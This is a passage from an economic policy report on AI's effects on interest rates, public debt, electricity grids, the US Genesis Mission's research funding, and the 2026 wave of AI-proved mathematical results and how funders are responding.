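where r now stands for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The other terms are people's impatience (ρ), the expected growth of consumption (g), the strength of their preference for steady consumption (θ) and the yearly risk of death (m). With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1 and m at zero, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. An expected catastrophe has a similar effect through m, because people who may not live to spend their savings save less.

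Real interest rates can rise even if investors are unsure that growth will speed up. With the same values, if investors saw a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth over the next year and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth, the real rate for that year would be about 5.3 percent instead of 3 percent.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields show real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They accept that the bond comparison shows only a correlation and that its observations overlap, so it contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. None of those economies was growing at close to 30 percent a year, so the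 relationship could be different at that speed.

### Can bond markets forecast AI?

If the theory is right, bond prices reflect investors' forecasts of AI's effects. In the online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Barhoumi and colleagues likewise find little evidence in current rates that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon.

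One objection is that the value of future wealth depends on what it can buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, a rich person in 2040 gains little from an extra dollar, so people have little reason to save. But if AI leads to a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to a life, an extra dollar may be worth more in 2040 than it is today, and people would save to afford the treatment.

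People might also save to secure a larger share of future AI wealth. In Maresca's (2025) model, each household's share depends on how much it owns when that wealth arrives. Households therefore accept lower returns on productive capital, and interest rates diverge from returns on capital. Interest rates still come under upward pressure well before any breakthrough, but their level is no longer a simple measure of expected growth.

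The argument from catastrophe is weaker than the argument from growth. Few people seem willing to borrow heavily in the belief that the world is about to end, because they would be ruined if it did not. Professional investors also have little reason to bet on disaster, since nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

Interest rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI, such as war, inflation and government borrowing, and Korinek points out that fear of job losses can hold them down. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that fast growth won't happen. They are better evidence of what it costs to prepare now, because governments can still borrow for long periods at rates that don't price in an AI boom.

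### Public debt when rates move first

Interest rates matter most to governments that already owe a lot. If a government's taxes exactly cover its spending apart from interest, its debt as a share of output changes like this:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate)

Both rates must include inflation, or both must leave it out. The formula gives these results if debt starts at 100 percent of output.

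| Interest rate | Growth rate | Change in debt after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 2 percent | up 2.0 points |
| 9 percent | 10 percent | down 0.9 points |
| 4 percent | 10 percent | down 5.5 points |
| 9 percent | 2 percent | up 6.9 points |

Any budget deficit before interest adds to the debt. With growth of 10 percent and interest of 9 percent, debt slowly shrinks relative to GDP, so an AI boom could improve public finances. But investors can raise interest rates as soon as they expect growth, while the growth itself comes only once companies adopt the technology. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that higher real rates could worsen the position of highly indebted governments during this transition, even if their long-term prospects improve.

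Three years of 9 percent interest and 2 percent growth would raise the debt from 100 to 122 percent of output. If growth then jumped to 10 percent while interest stayed at 9, the debt would take about 22 years to fall back to 100 percent.

A government pays the new rate only on debt it issues or refinances. If it refinanced a fifth of its debt each year, the average rate would rise by about one point a year, and the debt would reach about 112 percent after three years. A ministry can therefore protect itself by issuing longer bonds before rates rise. These usually cost a little more each year, but they also help in a boom, because old debt at 4 percent shrinks quickly relative to an economy growing by 10 percent.

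Countries that gain little from AI would be in the worst position. Lenders can move money across borders, so a boom in the United States could raise borrowing costs in a country whose own economy still grew by 2 percent. That country could face the conditions in the last row of the table for many years.

### Electricity and the queue for the grid

Countries also use forecasts to decide which power lines to build. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use 3 percent of the world's electricity by 2030. Georgieva cites this figure and notes that data centres will need more power by then than all of Japan uses today.

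The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres' electricity consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025, in line with the agency's projections, and by 50 percent in centres that specialise in AI. If data centres started from an illustrative 500 terawatt-hours a year, they would use about 1,100 after five years of 17 percent annual growth, but nearly 1,900 after five years of 30 percent growth. A grid planned for 17 percent growth would be far too small if consumption grew by 30 percent a year.

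The International Energy Agency considers AI's energy demand hard to predict because models are becoming more efficient while more people are using them and new abilities are leading to uses that need far more energy. It wants technology companies to disclose their energy consumption more systematically.

Grid constraints may keep data centres' electricity demand below even the slower path. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. On the slower path, data centres would use roughly 600 more terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 68 gigawatts.

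Some developers have stopped waiting and are turning to on-site gas plants. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70 percent in 2025, and that 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants could be supplying data centres by 2030. If they ran continuously, these plants would generate between about a fifth and two-fifths of the extra electricity on the slower path. They would also lock in emissions, and their developers would compete with ordinary power companies for scarce turbines.

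The connection queue is a poor guide to future demand because nobody knows which projects will go ahead. If a grid operator builds for all of them, households may end up paying for unused lines, but waiting for certainty will make new lines years late. Flexible connections reduce both risks by letting a data centre connect early if it agrees to cut its consumption, or switch to batteries, during the few hours when the network is full. The IEA estimates that flexible rules and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of waiting projects to connect in the near term. Most of that capacity would come from existing lines, so consumers would lose little if the AI boom ended.

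### If the boom stops

Alongside the IMF's October forecast, Athanasios Vamvakidis, deputy director of the fund's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, warned of several risks, Kurtenbach reports. They included an AI-related fall in share prices, rising bond yields and cyber attacks on the financial system.

Two days later, Georgieva described how the losses from such a fall could spread. The large cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend money on those companies' data centres. If a developer's revenue disappoints, a cloud company loses both the value of its stake and a customer. These companies have also begun to borrow heavily. Their share of new bonds from financially sound companies rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. Georgieva warned that in a severe case "the losses could spread around the world", because investors in many countries hold AI shares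 and bonds.

eWeek's *AI Is Quietly Propping Up the Global Economy, IMF Says* describes a milder IMF scenario from January, in which a broad market correction cuts world growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That would cancel most of the one-year gain from AI that Georgieva estimates.

A government that had already spent the proceeds of the boom would suffer more. Suppose it collects 24 percent of output in tax and commits itself to the spending that 4.6 percent growth would pay for. If growth turns out to be 1.8 percent, its annual shortfall after five years will be about 3.5 percent of output, and it will have to raise taxes or cut spending in a weak economy. If it instead plans for 1.8 percent and gets 4.6, it will have spare revenue as long as the labour share does not fall. Governments should therefore base permanent spending on the slower forecast and use the faster one to stress-test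 debt, benefits and the grid.

A crash would not be a reason to drop the fast-growth scenario. Internet companies lost most of their market value after 2000, but the internet still changed the economy. Chow and colleagues add that share prices are a worse guide to AI than interest rates. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. Shares could therefore fall even if investors became more confident that the technology would succeed.

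## The Genesis Mission: public research rebuilt around AI

Faster AI development raises economic growth only if it speeds up work outside the AI companies, and governments pay for much of that work through their research agencies. The United States has begun to reorganise its agencies around AI under the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the programme, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

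Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7 percent a year. Bloom and co-authors estimated that it had been falling by about 5 percent a year across the US economy. If that decline continued, research productivity would be about 40 percent lower after ten years, so reaching the goal would make it more than three times as high as it would otherwise be.

### A shared platform and 26 problems

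The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the energy secretary to build a shared research platform. It is meant to combine supercomputers and cloud computing with federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents that plan and analyse experiments, and robotic equipment that carries them out. A chemist could then train a model on decades of federal measurements, have an agent propose new compounds and send the best ones to an automated laboratory.

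The order gave the department 60 days to name at least 20 problems of national importance and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the department published 26 problems in February. They include fusion power, new materials, water forecasts, nuclear weapons and the digitising of old nuclear records. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that most grew out of existing projects at the department's 17 national laboratories. Some of the problems have numerical targets, such as building nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cutting their running costs by more than half, but others have none.

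In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected the first 278 research projects for the Genesis Mission. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. The teams get access to AI agents, partner companies' models and supercomputers. Selection only starts a negotiation, and the department can still withdraw before it pays. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 larger awards in October, worth $159 million, and put the first year's total at 297 projects.

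By late 2026, the programme had delivered a list of problems, a set of projects and some tools for the research teams. The teams selected in July had been working for at most four months, too little time for most experiments to produce results.

### New money or moved money?

The programme began without its own budget, and the order makes its main steps "subject to available appropriations", meaning money that Congress grants. The sums announced since come from several sources, and some of them overlap.

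| Money | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Mostly the Energy Department's regular budget |
| Competition for research teams, 2026 | $293 million | Mostly the Energy Department's regular budget |
| Budget law of 2025 | $265 million | New money, some of which pays for the awards above |
| AI supercomputers and quantum computing, requested for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Money that Congress had granted for hydrogen projects |
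| Agency commitments, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | The National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies |
| Company pledges, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |

Most of the public money was redirected from other uses. IFP traces the first two sums mainly to the regular budget, and *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the December awards went largely to national laboratories. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced the $5 billion, he confirmed that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. A House of Representatives committee left the $1.2 billion out of its spending bill.

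The administration has also asked Congress to cut research around the programme. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports a request of $7.14 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science in 2027, 13 percent less than before. APS News (2026) lists proposed cuts of 54 percent at the National Science Foundation and 47 percent in NASA's science division.

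Some of these cuts would damage the programme itself. One of the 26 problems is to predict the country's water supply with AI models trained on observations of the atmosphere and the land. Yet the same budget request would close a facility that measures the atmosphere, and new chips cannot replace the measurements that would be lost. The request would also end most of the department's management of environmental data.

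Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who runs the programme, has rejected reports that the office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). He also says Congress must grant more money for research and write the programme into law (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents users of the Office of Science, has asked Congress for $9.5 billion, about a third more than the administration requested.

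Congress may again refuse the cuts. The administration asked for a similar cut the year before, but the Office of Science kept a budget of about $8.2 billion. If Congress refuses again, Genesis would redirect a stable budget, which is easier to defend than redirecting a shrinking one. Scientists are still worried about which fields would lose funding to it. When the department set up a separate AI office in November 2025, Cho reported fears that it would take over parts of the Office of Science.

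### What stays scarce when designs are cheap

The economic case for the programme depends on which parts of research remain scarce as AI makes others abundant. Suppose a laboratory can test N designs a year and a share p of them work, so it finds N × p working designs a year. AI can raise p by proposing better designs, but N depends on equipment and staff. Once the laboratory has more designs than it can test, additional ones of the same quality add nothing. This is the weak-link argument from the growth models, applied to a single laboratory. A funder who accepts it would spend less on producing ideas and more on computing power, data, laboratories, trials and people who can judge the results.

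Good data can take decades to collect. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, began at the Energy Department's Brookhaven laboratory. Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, and the model's developers received a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. The Genesis programme is paying for similar work on RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. One of the October awards will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its present size so that AI models can learn from it.

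Building more laboratories is harder than copying data files. In an automated laboratory, an AI system chooses an experiment, robots mix and heat the samples, instruments measure them, and the system uses the results to choose the next experiment. The robots can work through the night and record failures as carefully as successes. Automation suits materials research, where many samples go through the same steps and a measurement takes minutes. It helps less when researchers must wait weeks for cells to grow, or when each experiment needs different equipment.

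Governments have started to pay for this step. Potomac Officers Club describes a $1 billion research effort by the United States and Japan that will begin with laboratories run by AI and robots. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) reports that companies and charities promised over $310 million for instruments and laboratory space for X-Labs, a set of federally funded research teams. Because private investors are also backing automated laboratories, IFP advises the Energy Department to automate fields that companies neglect, citing a new facility for microbes that live without oxygen as an example.

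Running more automated experiments also produces more results for people to interpret. An experienced scientist may have to decide whether a surprising measurement is a discovery or the result of a faulty instrument. Computers can check many mathematical proofs, but most experimental sciences have no equivalent way to check results.

### One protein, from design to patient

AI protein design shows how the bottleneck in research moves. A designer might want a new protein that binds to a molecule on the surface of a virus. An AI model proposes sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A laboratory then orders matching DNA, puts it into cells that produce the protein, and measures whether the protein binds to its target. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that about 11 percent of the proteins based on its general-purpose models' designs showed evidence of binding, across five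 targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose the candidates.

At that success rate, a laboratory needs few attempts. If each design has an independent chance p of binding, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each design has an 11 percent chance of success, a laboratory needs to test 26 designs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, compared with about 3,000 if each has a 0.1 percent chance. A standard laboratory plate holds 96 samples, so the higher success rate reduces the search from more than thirty plates to about a quarter of one. In practice the chances are not independent, because some targets are much harder than others.

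Once a protein passes the binding test, it must also block the virus, leave other molecules alone and survive in the body. It then needs animal studies, a reliable manufacturing method and several stages of human trials. Suppose laboratories can test 1,000 designs a year for binding and 50 binding proteins a year for their effect on the virus. Suppose also that one in ten of those 50 works and that there is room for two new trials a year.

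| | If 1 percent bind | If 11 percent bind |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested for binding | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proteins that bind | 10 | 110 |
| Proteins tested for effect (at most 50) | 10 | 50 |
| Proteins that work | 1 | 5 |
| Proteins that enter trials (at most 2) | 1 | 2 |

Raising the share of designs that bind from 1 to 11 percent produces eleven times as many binding proteins but only twice as many trials. A funder should pay for better design models or more binding tests when the share is 1 percent, but for trials when it is 11 percent, because more designs would no longer lead to more trials. Further laboratory tests would still help to choose the two best candidates, which matters because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

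Trials are slow partly because of biology, since it takes two years to learn whether a treatment is safe after two years, and partly because of how they are organised. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain's RECOVERY trial took about three months from enrolling its first patient to finding that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. Hospitals across the country used one simple procedure, and the trial compared several drugs at once. It also had many patients to recruit and a main outcome measurable within 28 days, so a trial for a slow disease could not match its speed. A funder could still pay for permanent hospital networks ready to test the next candidate treatment.

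The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is a more natural funder for testing new drugs than the Energy Department, because it provides most federal money for medical research. The Energy Department's protein project, led by the University of Washington, designs enzymes, and an industrial enzyme needs a pilot factory instead of a clinical trial. By spring 2026 the NIH had made about 10,000 awards, compared with around 18,000 by the same point in earlier years, according to APS News. If AI produces more candidate drugs, the United States could have fewer funded researchers to test them.

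### A flood of applications

AI makes grant applications easier to write but does not increase the number of reviewers or grants. Suppose an agency can fund 200 projects and receives 1,000 applications. One in five succeeds, and with three reviews per application the agency needs 3,000 reviews. If AI triples the number of applications, one in fifteen succeeds and the agency needs 9,000 reviews. The lower success rate gives each researcher a reason to apply even more often.

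The NIH met this problem early, when it found that one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, many of them apparently written with AI. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, and it rejects any that AI has substantially written. The cap is easy to enforce, though few researchers had been exceeding it. The ban is much harder to enforce because a careful user can edit AI-written text until software can't detect it. Even with both rules, a polished proposal no longer shows that the applicant spent weeks thinking about the research problem.

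E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reports that Genesis received over 5,000 applications for the 278 places, so fewer than 6 in 100 succeeded. Gil told Axios that the number of applications was about two and a half times the department's previous record. Cuts at other agencies may have pushed scientists to apply, so the number alone does not show how much AI contributed to the increase.

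One remedy is to ask for less writing and decide faster. In 2020, a private programme called Fast Grants offered money for COVID-19 research through a form that took less than half an hour to complete, and aimed to answer within 48 hours. Short forms give applicants little to embellish with AI, but reviewers then rely more on an applicant's record, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An agency could instead reject the weak applications and choose among the rest by lottery, so that reviewers don't have to rank proposals of nearly equal quality. A lottery favours people who submit more applications, so it needs a limit on applications per person, like the NIH's.

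The Trump administration has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which projects win funding. *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that the rule drew nearly 500,000 public comments. Kratsios defends it by arguing that fewer applicants now propose groundbreaking ideas, and he told Congress that the National Science Foundation would keep judging applications on merit. Reviewers do tend to prefer safe projects, but appointees without scientific training would find it harder to tell a bold idea from a bad one that is well written.

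### Grants of computing power

A funder can also give researchers access to AI instead of money. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes a programme, begun in May 2025, that gives scientists free use of its Claude models and now works with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. Such grants are quick to make because the company only has to add credit to an account. A funder can start with small grants and give more to the teams that use them well.

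The Genesis programme relies on this kind of support. Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1.5 billion from the chip makers Nvidia and AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). These pledges are hard to compare with cash, because a company may value its credits at the price it charges customers, which is more than it spends to supply them. Credits also buy more as prices fall. If AI of a given quality becomes 2.5 times cheaper each year, as Tadepalli estimates, $100,000 of credit will buy in two years what costs $625,000 today. Unlike cash, AI credits cannot pay for the technicians or microscopes a biologist may need.

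Critics worry that public science will come to depend on a few suppliers. Large teams in the Genesis competition had to include a company, and the 342 institutions in the July projects included more companies (157) than universities (142). A laboratory that builds its methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch when the free credit ends. The company could also raise its prices or withdraw the model, and other scientists might then be unable to repeat the work.

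The programme's defenders reply that the companies already have the best AI models and far more chips, so public scientists would fall behind without them. IFP accepts this but wants partnerships to give scientists private resources and skills rather than simply hand public money and data to industry. The order requires rules on who may use federal data and who owns discoveries, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. The department could reduce the risk further by requiring that projects be able to switch models and by funding open models that any laboratory can keep.

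### Britain's narrower plan

Britain published its AI for Science strategy in the same month as Trump's order. The British plan is much smaller than the American one, with up to £137 million in funding, and is organised around the scarce inputs: data, computing power, and people who understand both AI and a scientific field. A related British project, OpenBind, pays laboratories to measure how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, to produce new training data for AI models.

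The strategy also begins with one mission, while the United States has 26. By 2030, Britain wants to be able to develop drugs ready for human trials within 100 days. This target is easier to check than a doubling of scientific productivity, but it doesn't cover the trials themselves, which are the slowest step. Britain has separate plans to speed those up, including a target of cutting setup time from about 250 days to 150. The protein example suggests that Britain needs to meet both targets, since faster design would otherwise only lengthen the queue of drugs waiting for hospital trials.

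### Measuring a doubling

No one has agreed on how to measure scientific productivity, so the United States could miss the mission's main goal without anyone being able to prove it. Papers per dollar would be a poor measure, because AI can help a team write twice as many papers without the team learning any more. Patents have the same weakness. Bloom and co-authors measured technological progress per researcher, which is closer to what taxpayers want, but this measure responds slowly and also reflects private research.

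The order calls for a yearly report on scientific advances, publications, prototypes and the number of people using the platform. Most of these are counts of activity. IFP wants the department to choose fewer problems and give each a result that Congress can check, such as a stated fall in electricity costs. It points out that the order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists some dated targets from Gil, including quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercial fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. These are easier to verify, but a fusion plant that engineers had been developing for thirty years would not be the result of AI alone.

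The department could learn more by comparing the winners with the applicants it rejected. It had over 5,000 applications, so it must have turned down many that were almost as good as the winning ones. Independent scientists could follow both groups for several years and judge their results without knowing who had won. The department could also separate the effect of AI from the effect of money by giving all the teams in a new round the same funding and choosing at random which of them use the platform first. The judges would have to consider not only papers but also whether other laboratories could repeat the findings and whether anyone used the designs.

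## Mathematics in 2026: funding a field that AI has sped up

The Genesis teams have not had time to show results, but AI has already sped up mathematics. In the second half of 2026, AI systems answered questions that people had failed to answer for decades and, in one case, for 167 years. Mathematics is therefore the closest thing to a trial of what research funders would face if other sciences sped up in the same way.

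### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had fallen. In the six months to early December, 32 did, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The recent pace is at least 70 times the average for those 34 years.

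Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples, which are single cases that refute a general claim, made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of the results that people had found over the past decade. This doesn't support the idea that AI is good mainly at counterexamples, which might be expected because a machine can search through so many candidates.

Mentions in papers measure a problem's fame better than its value, and the count gives a narrow technical answer the same weight as a new theory. Records of what is open can also be wrong. On the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This error is less likely for the 100 best-known problems, which many specialists watch. The pace of 32 solutions every six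 months cannot last, because the rest of those 100 problems would be solved in about a year.

The most famous problem solved was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in about six weeks. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, the leading mathematician Terence Tao had estimated a month earlier that people and AI would prove it together around 2050. A funder that had planned its grants around his estimate would have been wrong by more than twenty years.

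### What OpenAI released on 6 October

OpenAI published most of its results in a single day. 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts from attempts at about 4,000 problems. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports more than 350 findings, including a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Depending on the count, the model succeeded on roughly 9 to 18 percent of the problems it tried.

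A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. In one of the three, the model had used +1 where the paper's conventions required −1. This made a count nonzero when it should have been zero, and a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two manuscripts used the same construction.

About 42 percent of the main results came with material that a computer can check. Specialists have to find any mistakes in the rest by reading the proofs, which takes far longer than the model took to write them.

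### How a machine certifies a proof

One of the October results shows how far a mechanical check can go. The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, concerns long lists of equations that each fix the difference between two unknown numbers:

x_i − x_j = b_ij (mod p)

"Mod p" means that the numbers wrap round after p, like hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, even when some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is "NP-hard" if p is large enough. This means that a fast method for it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, beating the best approximations is just as hard.

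OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. A person or an AI system first writes the claim in Lean, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib. Every step of the proof must then follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, as it would with a wrong sign like the one in the withdrawn manuscripts. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, nobody then needs to trust the model that wrote the proof.

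People still have to confirm that the formal claim matches the question they wanted to answer. For example, when Lean subtracts one counting number from another, it stops at zero, so 2 − 5 gives 0, whereas modulo 7 the answer is 4. If someone wrote the conjecture's equations with the wrong kind of number, Lean's kernel could accept a valid proof of a different claim. To catch this error, people have to read the claim and its definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long and would be unusable if people had to read it all.

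A certificate also does not explain why a result is true. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks studying OpenAI's proof with Khot, other experts and an AI model. Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that she identified the new idea as a code, a redundant way of writing values so that a few spot checks reveal errors. Earlier attempts had failed because the known codes were too limited. Moshkovitz then explained the construction in a three-hour public lecture that still left out part of the argument.

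People can understand an AI proof sooner if someone organizes the work of explaining it. In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced an AI proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. By the time Aaronson wrote about it, experts had gone through the proof and four theorists had published a readable account.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't settle who deserves credit for it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited the mathematical arguments to its system, while staff took responsibility for their correctness. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided who should receive it. According to *Math*, a news collection from AIAIAI.FYI, the institute's president told the BBC that the rules predate AI.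 Credit matters to funders because they use lists of published theorems to decide whom to support, and they can now learn much less about a mathematician from such a list.

### A survey of young mathematicians

Young mathematicians depend most on that credit because they need it to get their first permanent jobs. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a questionnaire about AI for their department. It spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate).

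About 70 percent of the young mathematicians surveyed said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3 percent expected academic posts to become harder to get. DeepTech reports that over three quarters felt the speed of AI was draining their motivation for research. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, yet more than 60 percent paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17 percent, or some 46 people, spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan, mostly because they feared falling behind.

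The survey is good evidence of distress but not of how widespread it is. With a random sample of 268, the 70 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, but people who were worried had more reason to answer and to pass the form on. If the form reached 1,000 people and only 30 percent of those who ignored it had become less likely to stay, the true share would be 41 percent. The question also asked about a change in probability, so someone who went from 90 to 85 percent counts the same as someone who has already applied for a job at a bank. The US government was also proposing to halve the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), so AI was not the only bad news.

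But almost everyone answered before 6 October, and nobody could take the proof of the Riemann hypothesis into account, so the mood may well be worse now. A funder could find out cheaply by asking all its fellows the same questions each year and recording who actually leaves.

### What should funders buy?

The main private response came on 15 October, when the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes the programme's purpose as paying mathematicians to evaluate what AI produces. OpenAI promised $5 million as well as models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to Claude, so the programme has less than $15 million in cash.

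Some rough prices show how different the choices are. The costs of a postdoc and of expert reading are illustrative.

| Purchase | Assumed price | Amount that $15 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level AI subscription for a year | $2,400 | 6,250 |
| Two specialists reading one manuscript for two weeks | $12,000 | 1,250 |
| Ten-week summer fellowship | $25,000 | 600 |
| One year of a postdoc's time | $100,000 | 150 |

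Access to models is the cheapest of these and the one that companies most readily give away. When students at the California Institute of Technology asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits for a weekend of problem-solving, the company agreed, and OpenAI matched it. More access may also help less than expected. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a productivity gain of about 50 percent, although AI now does in minutes some things that used to take hours. If the steps of research must stay in fixed proportions, a gain of that size means AI has taken over about a third of the work. A public funder should still pay for students who cannot afford a subscription, because otherwise keeping up will depend on wealth.

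Exposition, the work of making proofs understandable, is harder to get for free. At the price in the table, reading the roughly 400 October manuscripts without computer checks would cost about $5 million. The programme could afford that once, but not every few months. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's pledge as a reply to its critics. A company that pays for the reading of its own results could influence which ones get attention, though the foundation reduces this risk by managing the money itself. AI may also learn to write better explanations, so building permanent institutions around this task would be unwise.

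The students' weekend became an experiment in exposition. Several thousand people signed an open letter against it, fearing a flood of worthless papers and credit going to AI companies. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Tao and a colleague brought the two sides together. Both AI companies left, and Tao's nonprofit and the trading firm XTX Markets took over supporting the event. Under the new plan, teams would spend 40 hours looking for better proofs of old results, including one whose proof fills more than 250 pages. Some would then spend two months writing up their work with mentors.

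Formal libraries determine which parts of mathematics a computer can check, since Lean can only use concepts that someone has defined. Like the protein data behind AlphaFold, these libraries benefit everyone, so no single user wants to pay for them. XTX Markets is the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which supports this work, including a link between Lean and a widely used algebra program (Georgia Tech, *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*). The fund also offers seed grants and ten-week fellowships worth $20,000 to $30,000 (Renaissance Philanthropy, *AI for Math Fund*). The NSF funds a new institute for computer-aided reasoning, which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2025 (Roberts, 2026, *The NSF Mathematics Institutes*). AI can write much of the code for these libraries, but mathematicians still have to agree on the definitions.

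Good questions may become scarce next. Tao (2026) compares them to drinking water in a region surrounded by sea, because anyone can invent endless problems but very few are instructive to solve. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to their field and decide what they want to happen. A funder could help by paying people to develop new theories and pose problems, without demanding a list of theorems.

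The NSF's changes go partly in the opposite direction. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announces more prizes for goals that the agency can specify in advance. AI has made that kind of work cheap in mathematics, so a prize might mainly reward whoever has the most computing power. Stone also offers awards of five years or longer, which suit training and theory better. The letter covers all the sciences, and no funder has yet announced a plan that matches the scale of the change in mathematics.

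### Should the money go to people at all?

Some mathematicians see the wave of AI solutions as an opportunity. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection from the days after the release, he concludes that mathematicians should widen their idea of what they do instead of defending what AI cannot yet do. In the same collection, Henry Wilton accuses OpenAI of using up problems that a community had built over decades, and of not naming authors or sharing failure rates. Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

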